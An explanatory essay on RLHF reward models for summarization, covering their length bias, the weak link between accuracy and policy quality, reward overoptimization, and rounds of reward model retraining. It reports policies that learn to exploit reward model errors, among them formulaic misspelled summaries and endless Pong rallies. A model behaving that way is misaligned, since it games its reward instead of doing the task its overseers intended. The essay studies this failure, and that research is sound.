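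Some of these edits change a single word, and they show that the reward model is sensitive to such changes, though its score doesn't always move in the right direction. In a summary about a crush, replacing "I don't like her" with "I still like her" raised the score by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that a rater prefers the edit. In a summary about a friend who smashed the poster's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, changing the poster's loss from "a good friend" to a good phone lowered the score by 0.64.

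The reward models do better when an edit reverses the roles of the people in a summary, for example by making the person who ended a relationship the one who was left. The smaller model scored the original summary higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one did so 97.2% of the time. ROUGE-1 would hardly change, because the two versions contain nearly the same words. However, some reversed summaries may sound odd on their own, and a reward model could give those a lower score without using the post.

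The edits also reveal a bias toward length. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The appendix has slightly different figures and includes edits that made summaries longer:

| Edit | People prefer it | Larger reward model scores it higher | Smaller reward model scores it higher |
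|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Makes the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% | 81.2% |

People also prefer additions to cuts, which is reasonable because a longer summary can cover more of the post. The reward model is biased only to the extent that its preference differs from theirs. The larger reward model matches people on additions but falls ten points short of them on cuts, so nearly all of its bias appears in the cuts.

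Most of this doesn't show in the average because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, a share inferred from the figures in the table. If half the edits had shortened it, the larger reward model would have averaged 77.6% and people 82.4%, and the gap would have grown from about two points to about five. This matters for training because a policy can either add or cut text, and this reward model rewards adding too often.

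In some settings, length may account for most of what a policy learns from a reward model. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which PPO with length as the only reward produced results comparable to PPO with a learned reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues also wrote some deliberately bad summaries. They compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice, which adds length but no information. The smaller reward model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, the larger one only 58.4%. They also took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The larger reward model scored the original reference higher 74.5% of the time, the smaller one only 34.3%. The smaller model had probably learned to favor requests for advice from the relationship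 posts that make up most of the dataset, where such a request usually belongs in the summary.

These holes remained in the final reward models after four generations of training. Raters had probably compared few or no doubled titles. A larger network didn't reliably help, since it handled the request for advice much better but the doubled title much worse.

### More comparisons and larger models

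Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Adding data alone therefore improves the reward model slowly. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings and gains a little over three points. If the trend held, another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help, and leaving out low-confidence ratings made the reward model worse, even though those ratings were less useful than confident ones.

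By the same trend, the fourth generation of reward model should have been roughly half a point more accurate on average than the third, since it had 37% more comparisons, which is less than half a doubling. But this round of retraining was also the most likely to expose serious flaws in the reward model, because it included thousands of summaries from strongly trained policies. A gain of half a point could mean that the round fixed a flaw that would have ruined the next policy, or that it only added ordinary data.

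### Rare errors

A test on existing summaries weights each of the reward model's errors by how often it occurs in the test pairs, but training a policy changes how often each error occurs.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the baseline's summaries has a flaw that the reward model overrates. A test with 2,000 pairs of baseline summaries has about a one in three chance of containing at least one such summary. If it contains one and the reward model gets that pair wrong, measured accuracy drops by 0.05 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

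Suppose a policy is trained on this reward model with β at 0.05, and the flawed summary scores half a point above all the others, which score the same. The policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty raises the flawed summary's frequency relative to the others by a factor of about 22,000, so it makes up about two thirds of the output. In a real run the policy would stop short of this, and it might never write the flawed summary and so never learn to repeat it. But a policy that writes a million summaries has many chances to produce a flaw that a test of 2,000 pairs missed.

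A reward model can have high average accuracy and still produce a policy that writes bad summaries. An earlier version of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model gave high scores to summaries that raters disliked, once policies had been trained against it hard enough.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

If average accuracy reveals little about such errors, it should poorly predict which reward model produces the best policy. Several recent studies have tested this with general chat models instead of summarizers.

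Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. They also tested 113 reward models with best-of-16, in which each model chose among the same sixteen answers to each question from seven other test sets. Benchmark scores predicted how well the models did on this test, with a correlation of 0.87.

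They then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models gave weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave policies of about the same quality. Some top-scoring reward models gave much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run.

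Best-of-16 only picks among answers that the starting model already writes, and these are more like the answers in a benchmark. PPO can move the policy toward answers that no benchmark contains, which may explain why benchmark accuracy predicts PPO's results less well. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, so a run that improved and then collapsed would still look successful. Their results therefore probably understate the harm a flawed reward model can do.

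Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model stood in for human judgment, so the true improvement was known. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured accuracy on prompts from the training runs, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak correlation.

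Shang and colleagues' explanation is that some reward model errors matter much more than others. If a reward model confuses the worst and second-worst summaries of the beach post, both score below the policy's average, so training makes both rarer and the mistake does little harm. If it ranks a summary with an invented picnic above an accurate one, the policy learns to invent such details. Accuracy counts each mistake as one error. When the researchers ignored errors in which the wrongly favored output still scored below average, the correlation usually improved, but it remained under 0.4.

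Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives 1.00 to a bad summary and 1.01 to a good one ranks them correctly, but the policy learns almost nothing from the difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows as the variance of the scores among the policy's own outputs shrinks. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help if the reward model separates other models' summaries well but this policy's badly. Razin and colleagues show that this can happen, and that a less accurate reward model can then train the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one.

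In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, unlike the models described so far, which only produce a score. They picked two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example), and used each to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

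The models differed in the reasons they gave for their choices. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model picks the better answer but cites the bullet points as its reason. Gemini 3 Pro checked the models' reasons against reference explanations. When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3, its reasons failed this check 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

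Across the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation rose above 0.9. However, they tested few reward models and had trained some of them to give better reasons. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasons against reference explanations, most of which it had written.

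The presentation example shows how a reward model can pass a test and still reward a policy for the wrong thing. A reward model that counts bullet points looks accurate as long as the better answers in the test tend to have them. The policy can then add bullet points to a cold answer, and held-out pairs reveal the problem only if they include bulleted answers that raters disliked.

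## Training experiments judged by people

The most direct test of retraining the reward model is to train policies with and without it and have people judge what the finished policies write. This measures the effect of the reward model errors that a policy actually learns to exploit. Because the test takes full training runs and thousands of extra judgments, researchers have often had only one run of each kind to compare.

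### Fresh ratings against fixed ones

Ziegler and colleagues trained an online and an offline policy for each of their two summarization datasets. While the online policy trained, raters judged its summaries and the researchers kept retraining the reward model. For the offline policy, raters judged only summaries from the starting model, and the researchers trained the reward model only once. Each policy used 60,000 ratings, so more data can't explain an advantage for either.

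The two policies then summarized the same 1,024 texts from each dataset, and a majority vote of three raters decided which summary of each text was better. The online policy won on 64% of the TL;DR posts and 65% of the CNN/DM articles. The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR without explaining the difference. The 64% figure is safer because it comes with a description of the evaluation. When the researchers read the summaries themselves, they found that the offline policy often got facts wrong.

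The starting model may have particularly disadvantaged the offline policy. It was GPT-2, a general language model that had not been trained to summarize. The researchers found only 6 of 30 of its summaries accurate on each dataset. If accuracy varied independently across summaries, about 41% of the offline raters' four-way questions would have contained no accurate summary. Answers to those questions can't teach a reward model to prefer accurate summaries.

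Fresh ratings made little difference on two simpler tasks, in which a policy continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 ratings each, the offline and online policies tied at 50% on cheerfulness, and the online policy won 52% to 48% on descriptiveness. Offline policies with 20,000 ratings were hardly better than those with 5,000. The first 5,000 ratings had apparently trained the reward model well enough that fresh ratings had little to correct. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty to keep these policies at 10 and 6 nats from the starting model, which limited how much the policies could exploit errors in the reward model.

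The summarization result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. With 1,024 texts, the standard error of the 64% is only 1.5 points, so raters clearly preferred this online policy to this offline policy. But another pair of training runs might have come out differently. Ziegler and colleagues warn that runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human raters. Their warning is about the gap in ROUGE scores between the two policies, which they say may be largely noise, but it also applies to the human comparisons because those used the same policies.

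Their other comparisons give an idea of how large this noise is. The table shows how often raters preferred the online policy with 60,000 ratings to three others.

| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Offline policy, 60,000 ratings | 64% | 65% |
| Online policy, 30,000 ratings | 40% | 62% |
| Online policy, 15,000 ratings | 79% | 47% |

The online policy with 60,000 ratings lost to the one with 30,000 on TL;DR and to the one with 15,000 on CNN/DM, although it should have beaten both if more ratings reliably helped. Differences between runs can therefore apparently move a result by 10 points or more, and the online policy's win rate against the offline one was only 14 or 15 points above 50%. The online policy won on both datasets, which is somewhat reassuring, but this would happen one time in four if the two methods were equally good.

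The comparison also changed two things at once, because the online policy's reward model learned from fresh summaries and was replaced 19 times during the run, each time with a new random head. A policy that exploits a chance error in one reward model loses that advantage if the next model doesn't share the error, even when both learned from the same ratings. Ziegler and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training the offline policy with a series of reward models, each trained on its fixed ratings from a different random start, but they did not include such a run.

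The raters who judged the finished policies came from the same company as those who supplied the training ratings, and they followed the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation perilous, because it shows only that a policy has learned to please its raters. These raters are the right people to judge the first of the two gaps, the one between the reward model and the raters. But their judgments are weak evidence about the quality of the summaries, especially since the winning policies mostly copied whole sentences from the text.

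### The 2020 policies

Stiennon and colleagues changed the models, the starting point and rater training as well as the collection schedule, so their results can't isolate the effect of batched versus online collection. In the evaluations for their main result, raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, trained only to imitate references, the figure was 43%. For the larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%.

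Some of this advantage came from length, because the policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts a rater's choice from the systems that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered the larger policy's score to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised baseline of the same size.

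Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The trained policies beat the supervised baselines on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger policy got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for its supervised baseline and 23% for the reference summaries.

One post shows what a difference in these scores can mean. A woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she got no shifts that week. In the larger supervised baseline's summary, she was scheduled for the wrong week, and the rater gave it a 3 overall. The larger policy's summary correctly described her as not scheduled, included her wish to redeem herself, and got a 5. The reference summary got a 6, partly because it also included the detail that the boss was intimidating.

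The improvement carried over to news articles, although neither the policy nor the reward model had been trained on news summaries. The table gives average overall scores on CNN/DM.

| Source of the summaries | Average length (characters) | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger supervised baseline, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Larger policy, trained on ratings of Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
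| Supervised model of the same size, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger supervised model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |

The policy scored within 0.15 points of the same-sized model trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Among its own summaries, scores averaged 0.87 points higher for each additional 100 characters, so it would probably have scored better with longer summaries. How much better is unclear, because few of its summaries were close to 300 characters.

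These results show that a policy can learn something from ratings that it doesn't learn from imitating references, and that some of it applies beyond Reddit. They don't show how much the repeated retraining contributed. There is also no baseline that received a comparable amount of human work in another form, such as a supervised model trained on good reference summaries that the raters wrote in the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues considered this comparison but found it too expensive.

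### Training too hard against one reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately overoptimized policies. They trained a series of policies against the smaller third-generation reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had raters compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries.

At first, optimizing the policies against the reward model improved their summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, raters tended to prefer the policies that the reward model scored lower.

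Among the policies with published summaries, the most heavily optimized had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised baseline. Spread over 48 tokens, this is about 5.2 nats per token, so the policy was typically about 180 times as likely as the baseline to choose each token it wrote. For the final small policy, which had a divergence of 18 nats, the factor is about 1.5.

In one post, a tenant's landlord still hasn't repaired a fridge that broke a month ago, despite many discussions. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" This is followed by a complaint that the lease is harmed "both financially and relationally", a crudely worded demand that the landlord change, and the closing words "pls halp".

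The policy used almost the same wording for very different posts. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics describes a "dude" who stubbornly puts off his hobby, harming his fitness "both personally and academically". Other summaries also describe roommates, employees and girlfriends as stubborn, and most of the summaries end with the same profanity and a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. However, some of the facts are wrong. In one case, the reference describes a girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks, but the policy's summary describes a girlfriend who snoops.

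The formula looks like an exaggeration of a good summary of a relationship post. Such a summary might name the person causing trouble, mention what the poster has tried, describe the harm and ask for advice. The reward model had probably learned to favor each of these elements, but its training data probably had no examples that combined them in a text this bad. The misspellings and profanity are harder to explain, since raters are unlikely to have favored either in the training data. They may result from chance associations in the reward model that no comparison had corrected.

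This reward model had already been retrained twice, which didn't prevent the failure. But the optimized summaries in its training data came from policies at most 3.2 nats from their baselines. Raters had therefore corrected the reward model on policies close to the baseline, while the experiment tested it on policies up to 250 nats away.

A single batch of ratings would presumably expose this formula, because almost any rater would prefer an ordinary summary to it. Yet the sources listed for the fourth generation's training data include no policy beyond 19 nats. The paper also gives no matching curve for policies trained increasingly hard against the fourth generation, so it is unknown whether the last round of retraining moved the point at which quality starts to fall. The final policies wrote good summaries, but a KL penalty kept them within 18 nats of the baseline, and the penalty alone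 may have kept them from producing this kind of text.

Rohin Shah summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter in the LessWrong thread *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) and called the KL penalty important to the paper's success. Shah also concluded that optimizing a learned reward without limit is unsafe even with very large models.

Stiennon and colleagues also ran a milder experiment to compare reward models from different generations. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller supervised baseline and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE, on one of the two final reward models, or on an earlier small reward model trained on about three quarters as many comparisons. Raters then judged the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. But even choosing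 the best of 2,048 summaries moves the output only 6.6 nats from the baseline, so the experiment provides little evidence about the larger distances at which the earlier generation failed.

KL divergence is also an unreliable way to compare how much different methods damage summaries. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, raters found their summaries about equally good, although PPO had a higher KL divergence from the baseline.

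### What the frozen reward models leave open

Each policy from 2020 trained against a frozen reward model. Each new reward model was trained on more comparisons, including newer ones, and no pair of runs separates the effect of having more comparisons from the effect of having newer ones.

Two of the small policies had the same β and ended about equally far from the same supervised baseline, but one was trained with the third generation of reward model and the other with the fourth. If raters had compared their summaries directly, they would have shown roughly the total effect of the last round. Stiennon and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and it wouldn't have separated the effect of fresh summaries from that of the other changes between generations.

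A cleaner experiment would train two reward models on the third generation's comparisons plus an equal number of new ones. The first model's new comparisons would be of the supervised baseline's summaries, while the second's would include the latest policy's summaries. If a policy trained with the second reward model did better, the latest policy's summaries would be the likely reason. Each condition would need several runs, because the 2019 runs varied so much.

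Soon after the paper appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist similarly objected in the LessWrong thread that the project combines two nearly unrelated ideas, learning a reward model from ratings and using reinforcement learning to maximize a score. Nostalgebraist argued that the results don't show how much each contributes, so the reward model might be excellent and the reinforcement learning a poor way to use it.

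Nostalgebraist also objected that the final evaluation seems to have used the same raters who supplied the training comparisons. A model trained on someone's ratings should please that person more than a model trained without those ratings, so nostalgebraist compared the evaluation to testing a model on its training data. As with the 2019 policies, the objection is strongest against claims about quality in general. It matters less for whether the reward model predicts its raters well enough to be used for training, provided that the posts and summaries are new.

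Nostalgebraist's longer post, *on learning to summarize*, discusses the change from online ratings in 2019 to frozen reward models in 2020. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had found that training the reward model offline could lead to bizarre behavior, and concluded that feedback generally needs to continue during reinforcement learning. Nostalgebraist did not know how to reconcile this with the good results of 2020.

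### The 2017 test without fresh feedback

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task, averaging the results over five runs, and 5,500 for each Atari game, averaging over three. A program, not people, compared each pair of clips and chose the one with the higher true reward, such as more points in the game, so the comparisons were free of human error. They also used the true reward to measure how well the trained policies did.

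The versions without fresh comparisons performed poorly. In the table tennis game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that a policy encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. The early clips came from a policy that acted at random. It presumably missed most balls and rarely won a point, so its clips showed clearly that missing is bad but contained little evidence about winning. A reward model trained on those clips gives a high reward to a policy that never misses, even if it never wins a point. Comparing clips of the endless rallies with clips of a point won would have supplied the missing information.

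Several differences make the 2017 and 2020 results easier to reconcile:

- **Where the policy started.** A random Pong player shows almost none of the behavior it should eventually learn. A supervised baseline already writes readable summaries, some of them good, so raters can compare good and bad ones from the beginning.
- **How far it could move.** In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, one reader pointed out that the 2017 paper seems to have no KL penalty, while the language-model papers do. Without a penalty, a policy can move as far as the reward model's errors lead it.
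- **What the reward model had seen.** In the 2017 test, every comparison came from the beginning of training. The final reward model of 2020 had learned from policies that were trained on its predecessor and had moved about as far from the baseline as its own policy later would.

The last difference matters most for retraining. It means the good results of 2020 don't contradict the 2017 result, where the reward model never received comparisons of later behavior. The closer counterpart for summaries is the 2019 offline policy, which also did worse than the online policy. The 2020 results suggest that feedback can arrive in a few large batches without ruining the policy, at least when a KL penalty limits how far each run moves it. Ziegler and colleagues had expected this, citing simulated dialogue experiments by Li and colleagues in which online and batched training performed similarly.

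A reader of *on learning to summarize* reported in the comments that they had used the 2019 code to generate music. They let the KL divergence rise on purpose, collected the bad pieces that the policy found, and rated them in the hope of improving the reward model. This didn't seem to work, because the policy kept finding similar pieces that differed only slightly. The report is one person's recollection of one project, with no measurements, but it shows how a round of retraining can fail in practice, because the reward model may learn that particular examples are bad without learning what makes them bad.

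### A reproduction with a fixed set of ratings

Huang and colleagues had no human raters of their own, so their project should fail if fresh ratings of the current policy are always necessary. They trained reward models on comparisons that OpenAI had published, then trained policies built on Pythia, an openly available family of language models. None of those comparisons included a summary by a Pythia model, and the reward models stayed frozen during policy training.

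GPT-3.5 judged the summaries in place of people. It preferred the summaries from the best policy with 6.9 billion parameters to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and larger policies generally did better than smaller ones. This rate can't be compared directly with the roughly 70% of the time that human raters preferred summaries from OpenAI's larger policy. GPT-3.5 preferred longer summaries more often, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was a bias or the longer summaries were better. The trained policies still beat the supervised baselines at every length, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

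A fixed set of ratings of other models' summaries was enough to train policies whose summaries this judge favored. But OpenAI had collected many of those ratings on the output of its own trained policies, so they were not purely offline in the 2017 sense. They may already have corrected reward-model errors that any similar summarizer would learn to exploit. Huang and colleagues could have tested this by training reward models only on ratings of the supervised models' summaries, but they did not.

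The smallest policies were much less reliable. Huang and colleagues trained each size four times with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Two of the four runs with one billion parameters ended up producing the overoptimized text without spaces described earlier.

The reward model of that size also matched GPT-3.5's judgments on only about 40% of pairs, worse than chance, while the two larger ones matched them on 73% and 77%. It matched the human ratings 63% of the time, compared with 67% and 69% for the larger ones. GPT-3.5 and the human raters therefore disagreed in ways that affected the smallest model most. A low score from GPT-3.5 does not always mean that people would dislike a summary, although they would almost certainly dislike text without spaces.

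If the random seed can make two of four runs collapse, it could also have made the single online run and single offline run compared in 2019 differ widely, even if fresh ratings make no difference. Ziegler and colleagues used other models and settings, so their runs may have been steadier, but they did not repeat them to check.

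## Training experiments with a simulated rater

To avoid the cost of human judgments, researchers can replace the raters with a large reward model, called the gold reward model. It compares pairs of outputs, and its labels count as correct by definition. Researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels, and train the policy against the proxy. Since the gold reward model can score any output at almost no cost, they can track true quality at every step of a run and repeat the run with several random seeds.

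Most of these experiments train policies to follow general instructions, such as sorting a chair, a knife and a fork into furniture and kitchen items. The summarization experiments all use the TL;DR dataset, which is named below wherever it is used.

A gold reward model is an imperfect substitute for human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes one with 8 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries and chat answers. It reached 75.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons, close to the 72% rate at which two of OpenAI's raters agreed. But the gold reward model and the proxy are both language models with similar training, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. If the policy produces bad text that both models score highly, the simulation counts it as good. The simulation also omits the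 second of the two gaps, between raters' judgments and the quality developers want, because it defines quality as the rater's judgment.

### Overoptimizing a single reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no random error. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against these proxies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

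The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas for the gold score and settled on this one:

> R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is used because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no penalty, so d grows at a steady rate. α describes how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

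The score peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This is at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β times the distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the score peaks at 3.1 at a distance of 10.3 (106 nats) and falls back to zero at a distance of 28.

Larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the peak from 3.1 to 5.0, so a modest improvement in the reward model can make a large difference. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave none.

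Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. (Gao and colleagues only compared these two sizes.)

Best-of-n follows a slightly different formula, d(α − βd). The researchers chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it with n up to 60,000. This makes it less likely that the formula fitted the original data only because it was flexible. The PPO formula has a known defect near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

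Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but no better gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. If this also holds for summaries, OpenAI could have achieved the same effect on its summarizers by stopping training at the right time instead of using a KL penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

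### Extending the law to several rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run repeated retraining, but they used their law to estimate its effect. Suppose k rounds share a total distance d equally, and a new reward model lets each round start again at the beginning of the curve. Each round then gains:

> (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, adding up k of these gains gives:

> R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

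Splitting one long round into k equal rounds, with retraining between them, adds βd log k to the score. With the same invented values and a distance of 10, one round gives a score of about 3.1. Four rounds of distance 2.5 gain about 1.8 each, for a total of about 7.3.

The formula for k rounds replaces α in the original law with α + β log k. This makes the peak k times as high and puts it at k times the distance. Because KL divergence is the square of the distance, the KL divergence at the peak is k² times as large.

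| Rounds | Score at a distance of 10 | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 425 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 957 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 41.2 | 1,701 | 12.4 |

If the total distance is fixed, each extra round adds less than the one before. But a policy that moves 10.3 in every round gains another 3.1 each time, and under the formula the total gain has no upper limit.

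This optimistic result depends on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues state. The first is that α and β stay the same in every round, so the fourth reward model has to be as reliable around the third policy as the first one was around the starting policy. That probably requires as many new comparisons in each round as in the first, in which case four rounds need four times as many comparisons as one. The formula doesn't show whether using all those comparisons in a single round would work as well.

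The second assumption is that distances add up across rounds, which requires each round to continue training the previous round's policy. If training restarts from the supervised baseline in every round, the distance resets to zero and the formula doesn't apply.

The formula also has to fail when the rounds become very short, because the curve starts with an infinite slope. For 100 rounds at a distance of 10, it gives a score of 16.9, more than the 10 that the policy would reach if β were zero. Gao and colleagues expected some maximum number of useful rounds but did not estimate it. They also note that retraining does not change α or any losses it already includes, such as those from random noise in the reward model's scores.

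### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues ran the repeated retraining rounds that Gao and colleagues had only calculated. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their main proxies had 70 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they used the gold reward model to compare two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy on the comparisons, and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so policies could move hundreds of nats from the baseline. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

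In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, and ended below zero. For later rounds, the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised baseline each time and compared three training sets for the proxy: all comparisons so far, only the latest 1,000, or 1,000 sampled evenly across all rounds. By the fourth round, all three had prevented the collapse. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the even sample was slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

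The runs that used only the latest comparisons come closest to the experiment missing from the studies with human raters. The first and fourth proxies each learned from 1,000 comparisons, and the policies trained against them started from the same baseline. The main difference is that the first proxy learned from comparisons of the baseline's answers, and the fourth from comparisons of a trained policy's answers. More data therefore can't explain the improvement, which probably came from using the trained policy's answers. However, this configuration had only four seeds.

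Pooling's further advantage is harder to explain. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to the amount of data, as the pooled proxy had learned from 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. They didn't train a proxy on 4,000 comparisons of the baseline's answers, which would have shown how much of the advantage depends on having several rounds. The small number of comparisons may also exaggerate the benefit of retraining. If the threshold of 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found applies here, the first proxy had barely learned anything, whereas OpenAI's first summarization reward model was trained on more than 10,000.

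The gap between the average proxy and gold scores shrank each round when the researchers pooled data and restarted policies. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design they used.

Averages can hide errors on the few answers with very high scores, which influence training the most, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They diverged fastest in the first round, and later proxies were reliable over a wider range of answers.

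Policies that continued training from the previous round did much worse than policies that restarted each round. The continued policies overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Restarted policies whose proxy reward models used the same kind of sampled data improved in every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss of variety. Long training makes a policy's output increasingly uniform, and PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy still sometimes produces. OpenAI's overoptimized summarizer, with its fixed formula, would presumably have had the same problem, because even a perfect reward model can't reward an ordinary summary that the policy never produces.

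As a compromise, the researchers started each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final networks. Average performance improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. The method worked better with proxies of 160 million parameters, perhaps because policies overoptimized less against larger proxies to begin with.

They also tried reusing old proxies instead of old comparisons by averaging either the scores or the weights of all proxies so far. With the small proxies, this was no better than using the latest one alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the comparisons.

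The four rounds support the extrapolation's general claim that retraining lets a policy move further before its quality falls, but they neither confirm nor refute its prediction of a peak k times as high. That prediction depends on distances adding up, which holds for the continued policies, which had the worst results, but not for the restarted ones.

The formula can account for part of this failure. In the invented example, a round that covers a distance of 30 goes past the point where the curve returns to zero and loses 0.6, so four such rounds lose 2.4. But the formula also implies that a policy can recover once the rounds become shorter, because α is the same from any starting point, and the collapsed policies suggest that this is wrong. A fair test would continue the policy from round to round but stop each round before the gold score peaks, which is easy in a simulation and hard with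 human raters.

More rounds may not remove the remaining overoptimization either. The process would settle on a reward model that doesn't change when researchers retrain it on the outputs of a policy trained against it. Wolf and colleagues point to a proof that repeated retraining reaches such a reward model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, a condition PPO generally doesn't meet.

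### Which outputs to compare

A policy's latest summaries reveal the features that the reward model overrates, because the policy produces more of them, but not the features it underrates, because the policy learns to avoid them. For example, if a reward model wrongly penalizes summaries that mention people's ages, the policy learns to leave ages out, and comparing its new summaries doesn't reveal the error.

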